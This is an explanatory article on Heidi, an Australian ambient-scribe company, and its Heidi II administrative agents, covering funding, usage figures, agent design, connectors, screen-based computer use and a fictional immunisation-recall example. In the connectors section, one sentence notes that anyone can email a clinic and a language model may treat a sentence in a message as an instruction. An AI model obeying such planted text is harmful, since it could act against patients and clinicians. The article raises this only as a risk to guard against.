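# Heidi II: AI agents for the administrative work around medical visits

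## What is Heidi, and what did its software do before Heidi II?

Heidi is a software company in Melbourne, Australia. Its main product, also called Heidi, is an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note that clinicians have to keep of every visit. Regulators also use the terms "digital scribe" and "ambient voice technology". At the end of September 2026, Heidi (2026) announced Heidi II, which adds AI agents to the scribe. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. Heidi's agents take on the administrative work that a visit creates, such as referrals and recalls.

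Most public figures on the company's size and reach come from Heidi or from its investors, who have a stake in its success.

### From speech to a note

A scribe first uses speech recognition software to turn the conversation into a transcript. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then turns the transcript into a note.

In the second step, a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note. The transcript of a fifteen-minute visit contains greetings, small talk, broken-off sentences and the patient's complaints in whatever order they came up. A clinical note is short and has a fixed layout, often the history, examination, assessment and plan. The model has to select what belongs in the note, condense it, and translate phrases like "my chest goes tight on the stairs" into terms that the next doctor will expect. Either step can introduce errors. If speech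 recognition gets the name of a drug wrong, the wrong name may end up in a fluent note, and even with a perfect transcript, the language model can drop a symptom or add one that nobody mentioned.

Heidi says that its software transcribes the visit in real time and generates the note in the clinician's style and format. Heidi's *UK patient explainer* (2025) adds that because transcription happens live, the company never stores a recording. Notes that the clinician saves go into the patient's electronic health record (EHR), and Heidi connects to several EHR systems, including Epic, Cerner and Best Practice. The software can also produce referral letters, patient summaries and billing codes from the same conversation, according to *Heidi Health*, a profile by Blackbird, a venture capital firm that has backed Heidi through several funding rounds.

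The clinician remains responsible for the note. WWL, an English hospital trust, tells its patients in *Introducing Heidi* that the clinician always reviews and approves what the software has written.

Heidi at first ran on language models from other companies. It built its own because of slow responses, rising costs and a poor fit with clinical work, and its models now handle more than 80% of its workloads, according to Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout*, which draws on an interview with the chief technology officer, Yu Liu. To choose between models, Heidi shows doctors two outputs side by side without naming the model behind each. This is a sensible way to learn which note doctors prefer, but a weaker test of which note is correct, since a doctor may like the smoother draft and miss what it leaves out.

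### The third attempt

The scribe was the third product that Liu and his co-founder Thomas Kelly, a former doctor, tried to sell. Liu told Computer Weekly that they began with a chatbot for medical students to practise talking to patients, but it attracted few customers. They then built a platform for GPs (family doctors) that offered telehealth, appointment booking and prescriptions. Most clinics already had software for those jobs. Clinics that switched became up to 20% more productive, but Liu said that to displace something that works, "you need to be more than 100% better".

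Sources differ on when the company started. Heidi gives 2021, as does AusDoc's *Diagnosis, data and the doctor who raised millions from investors*. Blackbird gives 2019, as does Jobicy's *Heidi Health*, which names Oscer as the company's first product. The difference may be that 2019 marks the start of Oscer and 2021 is when the company took roughly its present form.

Heidi launched its scribe in February 2024, and by March 2025 it was used in more than one million consultations a week, according to the current online copy of an older funding announcement (Heidi, 2026). Use roughly doubled by October 2025 and reached 2.8 million visits a week by September 2026. Revenue grew faster than use. *Heidi Secures $340M to Transition from Clinical Documentation to Supervised Agentic Execution* (Pennic, 2026) reports that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, rose from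 US$1 million to US$50 million in the 24 months to April 2026.

### How free accounts led to hospital contracts

Much of that growth came from giving the scribe away. Capital Brief's *Heidi Health CEO Thomas Kelly on winning doctors* describes how Heidi went directly to doctors while rival firms pitched to hospital executives. A clinician can open a free account and produce unlimited notes without asking an employer to buy anything. According to *Heidi Health*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, revenue comes from individuals who upgrade to a paid plan and from practices and health systems, whose contracts include team management, EHR links and help with the rollout. In October 2026, Heidi priced the paid plan for individuals at A$120 a month, or A$85 with yearly billing.

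Blackbird's *Investment Notes* (2025) explains how free users led to contracts. Clusters of clinicians using Heidi in one organisation led to enquiries, or senior managers asked for an evaluation because "their clinicians are already using Heidi". Some departments paid from their own budgets to keep the scribe after a pilot ended, and the wider organisation followed later. Blackbird wrote this to explain why it was investing again, and it leaves out clinics that tried the free version and gave it up. Pennic does, however, list contracts with Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts, The Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne, every emergency department in New Zealand, and the Midlands region of NHS England, where Heidi is the sole supplier.

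A product that spreads in this way reaches the consulting room before the employer has decided anything about it. Heidi's own survey, released in July 2026, suggests that this is common for clinical AI in general. *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (Firmin-Guion, 2026) reports that the company questioned 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries in May 2026. Of these, 86% used AI daily or several times a week. Heidi describes the headline figure, 83%, in two ways. At the top of the release, it is the share of clinicians who took up AI before the rules for its use were finished. Further down, it is the share working without guidance from their employer, a formal policy or a recommended tool, and it is unclear whether that means all respondents or only the 57% who call AI a consistent part of their work. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because a doctor who started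 before the hospital had a policy may have one now.

The sample is a bigger problem. Firmin-Guion (2026) reports in *Pressure points* that fewer than 2% of respondents had never used AI. Other surveys have found much lower use. *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026) covers 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries, of whom 57% of doctors and 41% of nurses used AI for work. Heidi counted only people who used AI several times a week and still found a higher share, so its survey probably reached people who were already keen on AI, perhaps including its own customers. Firmin-Guion does not say how the company recruited respondents.

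Heidi also had an interest in the survey's result. It published the survey alongside an advertising campaign, and its head of legal and regulatory affairs, Yass Omar, urged healthcare organisations in the release to set up "clear, supportive frameworks" for AI. Those organisations are the customers for Heidi's most expensive plans. The 83% figure is believable for clinicians who already use AI a lot, and it fits Blackbird's account of how the scribe spread, but it is a poor estimate for clinicians in general.

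### Products beyond the note

Heidi began to move beyond documentation in 2025, when it added task lists. The software identifies follow-up actions that come up in a visit, such as ordering a blood test or writing to a specialist, and lists them for the clinician. Blackbird reports 45 million tasks in the first eight weeks. Heidi was handling about two million visits a week at the time, so that is nearly three tasks a visit. The figure counts tasks the software listed, which someone still had to do.

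On 24 February 2026 the company launched Evidence, a tool that answers clinical questions. A doctor might ask about the right dose of a drug and get a short summary with citations and word-for-word excerpts from the sources, so they can check the answer. Heidi (2026) says its partners include the BMJ Group, a medical publisher; NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England; and MIMS, a drug reference. Evidence is free for individual clinicians and runs in part on Claude, the AI model from the American company Anthropic. Pennic reports that Evidence answered more than 10 million queries between March and September 2026.

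Unlike a scribe, which works with what people said in the room, Evidence brings in outside material that bears on which treatment to choose. Kelly had earlier told AusDoc that Heidi would almost certainly stay out of diagnosis and treatment plans, though he did not rule them out forever. Evidence leaves the decision with the doctor, and Heidi insists that its software does not exercise clinical judgment. But the same company page lists "clinical decision support" among its areas of expertise, which comes much closer to the work Kelly said Heidi would almost certainly avoid.

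Alongside the launch, Heidi bought AutoMedica, a British clinical AI company that had taken part in the AI Airlock. In this pilot scheme, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, works through the problems of regulating medical AI on real products. Heidi said AutoMedica's methods would support Evidence and its experience with regulators would help Heidi expand in the UK.

Two smaller additions were a microphone and a live translation tool. Remote is a 21-gram clip-on microphone for hospital staff who move between rooms and often lose Wi-Fi. It records offline and stores the audio until it can sync. Heidi says the device then deletes the audio. In June 2026, Monash Health began trials of the translation tool, which it was developing with Heidi. Monash is a Melbourne hospital network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. The tool was to cover ten languages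 at first, according to *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026).

Comms, one of the new products, dealt with patients directly. BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia's Heidi launches 'Evidence' and acquires 'AutoMedica'* (2026) reported that it launched together with Evidence. Comms answered a clinic's phone day and night, rang patients with reminders, and handled bookings and follow-ups by voice, text and chat. According to Heidi's support page, the software gave no medical advice, and it passed the call to reception if the patient asked for a person or raised a serious medical concern. Staff could review a transcript and recording of every call. The company said the voice was natural enough that "patients often won't realise they're speaking with AI".

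Heidi was still advertising Comms to British practices as an "AI receptionist" in June 2026, but by October it stated that Comms "is no longer offered". It gave no reason in that statement, and no public explanation seems to exist. In an early copy of its February press release, Heidi (2026) announced Comms in the opening paragraph, but the company has since removed that sentence from the copy on its website. Poor sales, technical trouble, legal risk or a change of plan could each explain the withdrawal. It would help to know the reason, because Comms was Heidi's earlier attempt at software that takes actions as well as writing text.

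### The September 2026 funding

On 22 September 2026 Heidi announced US$340 million in new funding. Blackbird led a US$100 million Series C share sale, which valued the company at US$900 million, double its previous valuation. The other US$240 million came from the Customer Value Fund of General Catalyst, an American investment firm. Lagonsin (2026), in *Heidi raises US$340M to expand AI agents in healthcare*, and Pennic both report these figures. Dina (2026), in *Heidi raises $340m at a $900m valuation*, notes that the General Catalyst money is non-dilutive, meaning the fund gets no shares in return. Heidi now puts its total funding at US$436.6 million, more than half of it from General Catalyst's fund.

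The US$240 million is to pay for sales and expansion among large health systems. Pennic reports that this frees the share capital for research, clinical safety work and applications to regulators. Both were meant to support the plan to move from notes to agents. Kelly told Information Age (*Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status*, 2026) that he had always imagined AI doing "real work" under clinicians' supervision, and described the shift as "from documenting care to helping clinicians act on it". Heidi II followed six days after the funding announcement.

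## What did Heidi announce, and what does the figure of 10 million count?

The press release for Heidi II is dated 28 September 2026, but Heidi's fact page gives the launch date as 29 September. Time zones probably explain the difference. The Queenslander, an Australian news site, posted the release at 11:07 pm on the 28th, when it was just after 9 am in New York and less than an hour before midnight in Melbourne. Heidi is releasing the features in stages, by region and type of workplace, so not every customer got the software that day. In late October, Heidi was still inviting visitors to join a waitlist on parts of its website. By early December, the US home page read "Heidi II is here".

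In the release, Heidi describes a new version of its platform with three main additions: agents, Memory and peer-reviewed research. Clinicians give the agents instructions in plain language. Early uses include pre-charting (summarizing a patient's record before the visit) and panel sweeps (searching a practice's whole patient list for people due a test, vaccination or recall). Memory adapts the software to how a clinician writes. The research feature adds cited articles from publishers such as the New England Journal of Medicine to the software's answers.

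Heidi uses the name "Heidi II" in two ways. In the release and on the media page, it means the whole platform, including the scribe. On the fact page, it means only the agents, and the scribe is listed as a separate product. The difference will matter if the company publishes a number of Heidi II users, because a doctor who uses Heidi only for notes would count under the first meaning but not the second.

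### Ten million tasks from 2.8 million visits

Heidi says in the release that it supports 2.8 million patient visits a week and that these surface around 10 million follow-up tasks. The 10 million figure counts entries on Heidi's task lists. Heidi does not claim that its agents complete that many tasks.

If a GP tells a patient, "I'll write to a cardiologist, and we should repeat your potassium in two weeks," the software lists two tasks, a referral letter and a blood test. Heidi's figure of 10 million counts tasks at this point, when nobody has yet written the letter or ordered the test. Before Heidi II, the clinician or a colleague had to do both. Now an agent can draft the letter, but the clinician still has to check it, the letter has to reach the cardiologist, and the cardiologist's clinic has to offer an appointment. The count would usually be smaller at each of these later steps.

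Ten million tasks from 2.8 million visits is about 3.6 tasks a visit. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients in a day would have about 90 new tasks, so many of them are probably small. The rate was nearly three a visit when Heidi introduced task lists in 2025, and the company has not explained the rise. The software may be finding more of the work that comes up in a visit, or splitting the same work into more tasks.

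Heidi reports more than 400 million tasks and more than 175 million visits since the scribe's launch in February 2024, a lower rate of about 2.3 tasks a visit. A lower rate is expected because visits before 2025 produced no task lists.

Newer totals allow a rough check on the weekly figures. Heidi's *The impact of an AI Care Partner in healthcare* lists 448 million tasks and 187.7 million patient interactions by late October. That is about 48 million more tasks and 13 million more visits than in September, a month earlier, or roughly 11 million tasks and 3 million visits a week. These rates are consistent with the weekly figures, though the match could be partly luck because Heidi had rounded the September totals. The page describes the tasks as "created", which sounds a little more like finished work than "surfaced", but the total appears to continue the same count.

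It is less clear what Heidi means by a visit. The release gives a figure of 2.8 million "patient visits", while the media page gives the same number for "patient interactions" and, further down, "patient sessions". Landi (2026), in *Heidi lands $340M to build 'AI care partner' for clinicians*, also reports interactions. Heidi does not define these terms alongside the figures, so two recordings from one appointment might count as one or two. Heidi also sells to vets, so the figure presumably includes some animal patients.

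### "Autonomous" or supervised?

The figure of 10 million has a different meaning in a trade report published on 2 October, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026). The headline implies that agents will carry out all 10 million tasks on their own, and a hurried reader could take the figure to mean 10 million visits.

The article under the headline is closer to the release. Pennic writes that scribes identify the tasks and that agents present drafts for the clinician to sign off. But Pennic attributes the 10 million to "ambient AI scribes" in general, when the number covers only Heidi's. Ten days earlier, Pennic had called the same plan "Supervised Agentic Execution" in the headline of a report on the company's funding.

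Heidi worded its release more carefully. It calls the work "administrative", while Pennic's headline uses "clinical". It says the tasks "can be acted on", which describes what the software can do but not how often anyone uses it. It also says the agents do routine work "with clinician supervision".

"Autonomous" is fair in the sense that the agent needs no new prompt for each step once a clinician has given an instruction. But in medicine the word suggests that nobody checks the result, and Heidi says the result comes back to the clinician for review.

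The company is still partly to blame for the confusion. Its chief executive, Thomas Kelly, says in the release that Heidi can now "create the tasks and complete them", though he adds that clinical judgement and approvals stay with the clinician. The release also contrasts Heidi II with the time when tasks went back to the clinician. A reader could easily miss that the clinician still has to check a draft, even if that may be much less work than writing a letter from scratch.

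Heidi's later advertising fits the supervised reading better. In early December, Heidi listed 24 example jobs on its US home page. About half of the descriptions have the clinician check, confirm or approve something, such as a message recalling a patient after a test or a merge of two duplicate patient profiles. Most of the other jobs produce something to read, such as a briefing on the day's appointments. None of the descriptions has an agent messaging a patient without approval. Heidi selected these examples, though, and how much approval a job needs in practice also depends on the settings a clinic chooses.

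How the agents are described affects what people object to. Three days before the launch, Information Age reported that Heidi planned a "care partner" that would suggest clinical decisions and take "supervised action". Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, responded that "AI agents making health decisions is worrying". The agents Heidi released prepare charts and draft letters, so that objection applies less to them than to the agents in Pennic's headline.

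### Where Heidi sells it, and at what price

Heidi has users in 190 countries, but it sells Heidi II in only five: Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Canada and South Africa. Heidi II is not yet available in the UK, the rest of Europe or non-English markets. Differing rules for medical software may be part of the reason.

The UK is a large market to leave out. Heidi credits its software with 9.5 million hours of "support" to British clinicians since launch, compared with 23.6 million hours in Australia. The 10 million figure is global, so it includes tasks from visits in the UK and elsewhere in Europe, where Heidi's agents cannot yet act on them. Heidi does not break the number down by country.

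Within the five countries, access depends on the plan. The prices below are the Australian ones from October 2026.

| Plan | Price per person | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | At most a few tasks a month |
| Clinician | From A$120 a month, or A$85 a month with yearly billing | Included, up to a monthly allowance |
| Practice | A$130 a month, billed yearly | Included, up to a monthly allowance |
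| Enterprise | Negotiated | Included; terms negotiated |

Heidi's own pages are inconsistent about the free plan. According to the fact page, agents are available from the Clinician plan up. But a help article on pricing says free accounts get 10 actions a month for several features, including "new in-session agentic tasks". Another help article, which compares the plans, gives a limit of 10 uses every seven days for custom templates and the chat assistant. At least one of the two articles is probably out of date. Either way, a free user might be able to try an agent but could not rely on one for daily work.

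Each paying user also has a monthly limit on agent use, which depends on whether they have a Standard or a Max seat. The administrator of a Practice team can move individual members up to Max. The pricing article lists unlimited "agentic actions" on the Clinician and Practice plans, but there the phrase refers to exports, emails, slides and PDFs. Neither help article gives the size of the monthly agent allowance, so a clinic that wants to search its whole patient list every night cannot tell from them whether Standard seats would be enough.

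A doctor who works alone may also need the more expensive Practice plan, which is required for full links to EHRs. The Clinician plan has limited links or none, depending on the EHR. Because the product is supposed to work inside the patient's record, this could matter more than the A$45 a month difference between the plans' yearly prices.

### What Heidi has not published

Heidi's public figures describe visits, hours and surfaced tasks. The newest item in its media room in late October dated from August, before the launch, and the US home page in early December had no numbers on agents either. No public figure seems to exist for any of the following:

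- The number of tasks that agents have completed. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether agents handle a large share of the 10 million or a tiny one.
- The share of drafts that clinicians approve unchanged. A high share could mean that the drafts are good, or that clinicians approve them without reading closely, so the figure would need a separate check of the drafts' quality.
- The number of failures. Heidi says that when the software cannot complete a task, it tells the user and explains why. The company could count those cases. It would be harder to count the cases where an agent finishes the job and gets it wrong.
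- The number of clinicians and practices that use agents. Paying for a plan that includes them is not the same as using them.
- The number of surfaced tasks that clinicians delete because they are wrong, duplicated or unnecessary. This would show how many of the 10 million were worth doing in the first place.

The release offers a testimonial instead of such figures. Raymond Brown, a doctor at Capital ENT & Sinus Center, says that Heidi loads his schedule, finds pathology results and writes a pre-visit note that he can read in thirty seconds. This is a believable account of one good use, but a buyer can't learn from it how often the note leaves out a result.

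Digital Rights Watch's other complaint, made to Information Age, is that agents "will inevitably do things that the developers don't expect and haven't tested". This applies to administrative agents as much as to clinical ones, and the failure count would help to settle it too. The group's head of policy, Tom Sulston, wants the government to make companies show that they are accountable for the quality of these products. Heidi has described its safeguards, including internal clinical safety teams that review features before and after release, but has so far not published how often they catch a problem.

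It may be too early for usage figures on the agents. Heidi II had been out for less than ten weeks in early December, and a staged release starts with few users. But Blackbird reported a task count for the first eight weeks of Heidi's task lists, so the company can produce early usage figures, though it has not yet done so for the agents.

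## How does a Heidi II agent carry out a task?

Heidi has described what a clinician sees when an agent runs but has published little about the underlying software. It does not seem to have named the AI model behind the agents. Heidi's own models handle most of its workloads, and Evidence runs partly on Claude, but this doesn't show which model plans an agent's work.

### From request to result

Heidi II opens on a screen called Home, which shows the clinician's patients, sessions and tasks for the day. A session is the file Heidi keeps for a visit, with the note and any letters that follow from it. Home probably builds on updates from the summer. In July, Heidi introduced a Patients view with each person's history, medications, allergies, files and past sessions (Heidi, 2026). A month later, it gave administrators and assistants a list of every session across their team (Heidi, 2026).

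Suppose a GP types, "Prepare my charts for this morning." She can attach material such as past sessions, particular patients or a file from outside Heidi. The scribe already used such material. Heidi's *American Psychiatric Association (APA) Question Responses* (2025) explain that the scribe writes notes from the transcript and anything the clinician puts in a "context" tab.

Heidi describes the chart job in three steps on its Canadian home page. The agent first reads the morning's appointments and opens a session for each patient. It then goes through each chart and writes up the problems, medications and recent results, citing the record for every line. Finally, it produces a briefing with one line per patient, in appointment order, and flags the complex visits.

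The software probably runs in a loop between the request and the briefing. Heidi has not published its design, but most agents built on language models work this way. The model receives the request, the attached material and a list of tools, each with a short description, such as "get the appointments for a date" or "open a patient's record". It writes a call to one of the tools. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

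The GP doesn't have to prompt each step because the agent uses each result to choose its next call. If the schedule has nine patients, the agent opens nine charts, and if one chart has no recent results, it can look for a scanned letter. An early mistake also affects later steps, so if the agent fetches Tuesday's schedule instead of Monday's, it will prepare good summaries for the wrong patients.

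The run ends when the agent returns a result for the GP to review or explains why it could not finish. Some of the example jobs have a similar rule for missing information. In one, the agent checks patients' insurance through Availity, an American service that connects clinics with insurers, and leaves blank any amount it can't find. In another, it fills in a form from the patient's record and asks the clinician for whatever is missing.

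### Running a job on a schedule

A clinician can save an agent job as a Routine, which runs on a schedule for one person or a whole practice. A Routine can also work through a list of patients in one go.

A Routine can start with nobody at the desk. A GP who asks for a chart summary will probably notice within minutes if the agent misunderstood the request. If the agent misunderstands a Routine that runs every Monday at 6 a.m., it will repeat the mistake each week until someone looks closely at the output.

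Heidi has not explained whether a Routine stores fixed steps or only the instruction. If it stores only the instruction, the model makes a new plan each time, and two runs on the same data could take different steps. It is also unclear whose access rights a practice-wide Routine uses. A receptionist, a nurse and a GP may each see different parts of a record, so a Routine with the GP's access could show staff information they would not normally see.

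### Memory, journals and the practice's own procedures

The name "Memory" is older than Heidi II. Heidi's changelog, *Progress Notes*, has an entry called "Memory" from before July 2025. In Heidi's *September 2025 updates* (2025), Memory was the part of the settings where users could upload lists of word replacements and standard phrases. Heidi's help article *Memory and Defaults* still described this version in early December 2026. In this version, a clinician can add a misspelled word and its correction, or save a block of text as a "snippet" and insert it with a short command.

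The version of Memory that Heidi announced in September is supposed to go further, keeping users' edits so they don't have to repeat them, according to Pennic. Heidi says clinicians can view what Memory holds, change it or turn the feature off. The help article lists the feature under Settings > Memory but doesn't cover turning it off or learning from edits.

One job on the home page suggests how Memory could learn. The agent reviews the changes a clinician made to the day's notes, groups recurring corrections, and proposes new word library entries, automatic editing rules or template changes. The clinician then approves or rejects them. If Memory learns this way, it holds a list of plain rules that a doctor can read and delete. It may also pick up preferences without the clinician's approval, and those would be harder to inspect.

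Such rules suit abbreviations better than drug names, although Heidi gives misheard drug names as an example of what the job can catch. Suppose the software twice writes Celexa, an antidepressant, when the doctor said Celebrex, a painkiller. A rule that replaces Celexa with Celebrex would correct that mistake in future notes, but it would also put the wrong drug in the note of the next patient who takes Celexa. Clinicians can already make such a rule by hand with the find-and-replace tool, which can apply a change to all future notes.

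Agents can also search full-text research in journals, which Heidi calls "agentic search". The model reads the first results and can rephrase the query before it answers, whereas an ordinary search runs one query and leaves the reader to sort through the results. Full text helps because an abstract often leaves out which patients a trial excluded, or how the dose changed for people with poor kidney function. Clinicians can follow a citation to the complete article if they subscribe to the journal. Otherwise, they may not be able to check the passage behind an answer unless Heidi shows an excerpt, as Evidence does.

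For office work, the practice's own procedures matter more than journals. Many clinics have standard operating procedures (SOPs), which are written instructions for staff on jobs such as recalls. Heidi says its agents can follow them. The software most likely adds the SOP to the model's input along with the request. If so, a practice could change what the agent does by editing the SOP in ordinary English.

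People write standard operating procedures for colleagues who already know the clinic. "Chase abnormal results promptly" is enough for an experienced nurse, who knows which results can wait until Monday. An agent without that knowledge has to rely on its general training or ask, and Heidi has not described when its agents ask.

### Connectors

A connector is a built-in link that lets Heidi read from or write to another system. It sends a structured request, such as one for all appointments on 30 November, and gets structured data back. The table shows some of the connectors listed in Heidi's online directory in mid-November.

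| System | What Heidi can read | What Heidi can write |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Mail | Drafts, new messages and replies |
| Outlook | Mail | Drafts, new messages, replies and calendar events |
| Google Sheets | Recall lists and audit trackers | New rows |
| Google Docs | Letters, protocols and templates | New documents, and additions to existing ones |
| athenahealth (EHR) | Appointment schedule | Notes, in structured fields of the chart |
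| Altera (EHR) | Which patient's chart is open | The finished note, for review and sign-off |
| Epic and Oracle Cerner (EHRs) | Not stated | Notes |

The mail connectors can send messages as well as draft them, so an approval setting has to stop unchecked emails from going out. The Google Sheets connector is more limited. If Heidi can only add rows, an agent could log a new call to a patient but not mark an existing entry as done.

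The directory's EHR entries mostly concern notes and schedules, and none mentions test results or vaccination records. The Epic entry also includes "clinical task automation", without further detail. In the release, Heidi promised more, including the ability to answer questions using the EHR and to read and write appointments and clinical mail. The directory may be out of date or incomplete, because it omits Slack and Availity, which some of the jobs on the home page use. A practice would have to ask Heidi what the connector for its own EHR can read.

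The type of link also matters. Heidi separates embedded integrations, which put a small Heidi panel inside the EHR, from connected ones, which open in Heidi and exchange more data. *Connect Heidi Health AI*, a guide from the Australian practice software maker Halaxy, shows the embedded kind. The clinician opens the panel for one patient, checks the note and clicks "Push Note". This works well for a single note, but not for a job that covers 900 patients.

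Connectors can break when a password expires or the other company changes its data format. MediRecords, another Australian EHR company, links repeated logouts from Heidi's scribe to a build-up of stored data in the browser, and tells users to clear it. A doctor at a desk can do that in a minute, but if a logout happened during a Monday morning Routine, the job would probably stop until someone arrived.

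A failure that produces no error message is more dangerous. If a connector does not cover a field, the agent may receive an empty answer and treat it as "no vaccine given". Data can also be linked to the wrong patient. In 2025, Heidi began to link sessions automatically when patients' demographic details matched, and users could accept or reject the suggested links. This matching could confuse twins, who often share a surname, address and date of birth. Incoming mail is also a risk because anyone can write to a clinic's inbox, and a language model may treat a sentence in a message as an instruction.

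### Computer use

If no connector exists, an agent can operate the other system through its screen. In the usual design, the software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which works out what is on the screen and chooses an action, such as clicking a particular point or typing text. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. To find one blood test, the agent might have to search for the patient, open the results tab, scroll down and read a number from a table, with a screenshot at every stage.

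Heidi's *Widget and Chrome Extension improvements* describes an earlier tool, a browser add-on that floated next to any web-based EHR and could push information into the patient's record. The clinician still had to find the right patient and page. With computer use, the agent also finds them.

Heidi says the new method works across the record, the calendar, the inbox, the patient portal and "even systems you never thought possible". Pennic describes its purpose more narrowly, as reading data and drafting communications. Heidi has not published a list of tested systems or an explanation of where the agent runs. It could operate on the clinician's own screen, where someone might notice a wrong click, or on a remote machine that nobody watches.

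Screens change more often than connectors do. A supplier moves a button, a pop-up covers the page, or the login times out. An agent may recover because it can look at the screen again, whereas a fixed script would keep clicking in the old place. The agent has more trouble with information that isn't on the screen. If a list shows 50 patients at a time and the agent misses the link to the next page, its report will look complete but cover only the first 50.

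Computer use is also harder to restrict. A clinic can give a connector permission to read appointments and nothing else. An agent that works through the screen can, in principle, do anything the account it uses permits, including changing a prescription. A careful clinic would give it a separate account with few permissions, if the EHR allows that.

### Example: a weekly sweep for overdue immunisations

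Heidi names immunisation sweeps among the early uses of its agents, but its home page did not include one in late October. The closest job there compares the tests a clinician ordered with the results that have come back, lists those that need action and drafts a message to the patient, which is sent once the clinician approves it. A sweep at a fictional New Zealand practice shows how the parts could fit together. The patients and the Routine are also fictional, but the recall timetable is real.

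A nurse at the practice saves this instruction as a Routine for Mondays at 6 am: "Find the children on our list who are overdue for a vaccine. Give the next step for each one under our recall procedure and draft any messages. Do not send anything." She attaches the procedure, which follows the timetable in Health New Zealand's *Guidelines for immunisation management in primary care*. A pre-call is a reminder before the vaccine is due. Outreach services follow up families the practice has not managed to bring in. The timetable has the same intervals for all childhood vaccines due between three months and four years of age.

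| Step | When the practice takes it |
|---|---|
| Pre-call | About two weeks before the vaccines are due |
| First recall | On the due date |
| Second recall | About two weeks late |
| Third recall | About four weeks late |
| Referral to outreach | About six weeks late |

An agent could make a mistake even with this clear timetable. The nurse asked for "overdue" children, meaning everyone past the due date. But Health New Zealand's original uses "overdue" only at the head of the last column, for children who should go to outreach. An agent that used that meaning would leave out a child whose three-month vaccines were five weeks late. The nurse could prevent this by writing "any child past the due date with no vaccine recorded".

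The agent then needs data on each child: date of birth, vaccinations, earlier recalls, coming appointments, contact details, and any note that the parents declined a vaccine or a doctor advised against one. Heidi says its connectors can read appointments and recall lists in Google Sheets. The vaccination dates have to come from the EHR, through a connector if one covers them and otherwise through the screen.

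The agent works out each child's age, looks for the vaccines due by that age, and checks any that are missing against the timetable and the earlier contacts. On Monday 30 November 2026, the list might include these four children.

| Child | Age | What the agent finds | Proposed next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 months, 16 days | No 3-month vaccines; one recall sent | Second recall; message drafted |
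| Ben | 16 months, 20 days | No 15-month vaccines; three recalls sent | Refer to outreach; letter drafted |
| Caleb | 4 years, 10 days | No 4-year vaccines; appointment on Thursday for earache | No message; remind the GP to offer the vaccines |
| Divya | 13 months, 2 days | No 12-month vaccines; new patient with a scanned record from Australia | Nurse to check the scan first |

The nurse reads the list when she arrives. In Divya's case, the scan may show that she had the vaccines before the family moved, so a recall would annoy her parents and a repeat dose might be unnecessary. An agent that can read scanned documents could find this itself, but the nurse should still compare the dates with the New Zealand schedule. The nurse may also know that Ben's mother is in hospital, which nobody has entered in the record.

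Ana's message can be short: "It's time for Ana's 3-month vaccines, which are free. Please call us to book." This resembles the sample texts in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Reminder and Recall Strategies*, which also ask parents to call the practice. The nurse can approve the message, reword it or delete it. Once it is approved, the agent could send it by email. Heidi no longer offers phone calls to patients, and its directory lists no text-message service, so a practice that usually texts parents might have to copy the message into another system.

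Staff should still phone some families. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, calls from office staff tend to work better than automatic calls, though they often take more staff time. Health New Zealand's *Best Practice Pre call and Recall for 6 week immunisations* (2024) advises practices to recall Māori and Pacific families and others who find it hard to get care first, and to consider assigning staff to phone them. The agent could sort the list in that order and leave the calls to the nurse.

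The practice also has work to do before the first sweep. PCC, an American company that makes software for children's doctors, advises practices to clean up their patient lists before a large recall (*Why and How Pediatric Practices Should Launch a Recall Initiative Today*). Otherwise, parents who moved away years ago may get messages, and a child with two records may look unvaccinated in one of them. Heidi's example job for merging duplicate profiles could help with the second problem, but it scans only the day's list.

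Practices can find overdue patients with fixed rules instead of a language model. MediRecords' *Preventative Health Alerts User Guide* describes alerts that work this way. For cervical screening, the software flags patients recorded as female who are at least 25 and have no Pap smear result from the past two years. The same records always produce the same list, and anyone can check the rule. But the rule can become outdated. Australia replaced the two-yearly Pap smear with a five-yearly HPV test in December 2017, so the rule in the guide would flag many women who are not due.

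The agent is more useful for the steps that follow, such as reading Divya's scan, noticing Caleb's appointment and drafting Ben's referral. A cautious practice could check that the EHR's fixed rule is current, use it to list who is overdue, and give that list to the agent. If a child were missed, staff could then more easily tell whether the rule or the agent had left the child out.

### Agents from companies that control the record

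A company that makes an EHR can skip much of the work of reaching the data. Oracle, which owns Cerner, describes agents that summarise charts and draft notes and orders "within a unified patient record". An Oracle agent looking for overdue vaccines could query the database directly, under the access rights staff already have. Oracle also plans for its agents to track which hospital patients are ready to go home.

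Products called "agents" do different things, though. *Clinical AI Agent CAA Preferences and Tips* (2026), a guide to Oracle's Clinical AI Agent from the Maine hospital group Northern Light Health, tells clinicians using personal devices to choose a patient, select a type of note and start recording. As of June, the software did not write discharge notes. Oracle's product is an ambient scribe, so a buyer who compares it with Heidi II because both are called agents would be comparing different kinds of product.

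In August 2025, Epic, the largest supplier of EHRs to American hospitals, announced Art, an assistant for clinicians, and Emmie, an assistant for patients. MEDITECH, another American EHR company, has worked with Google to add search and summaries to its Expanse record. Like Oracle, both decide what their own software can read and what outsiders can connect to.

This leaves Heidi dependent on its competitors. Heidi's directory features two integrations, Oracle Cerner and Epic. It also lists athenahealth, which has launched agents that communicate with patients day and night, according to Rock Health's *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?*. That is close to the work Heidi gave up when it withdrew Comms. An EHR company could favour its own agents by limiting what a connector reads or charging more for access. Computer use gives Heidi a way around a missing connector, but an EHR company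 could block that too, through its contracts or technical checks for automated use.

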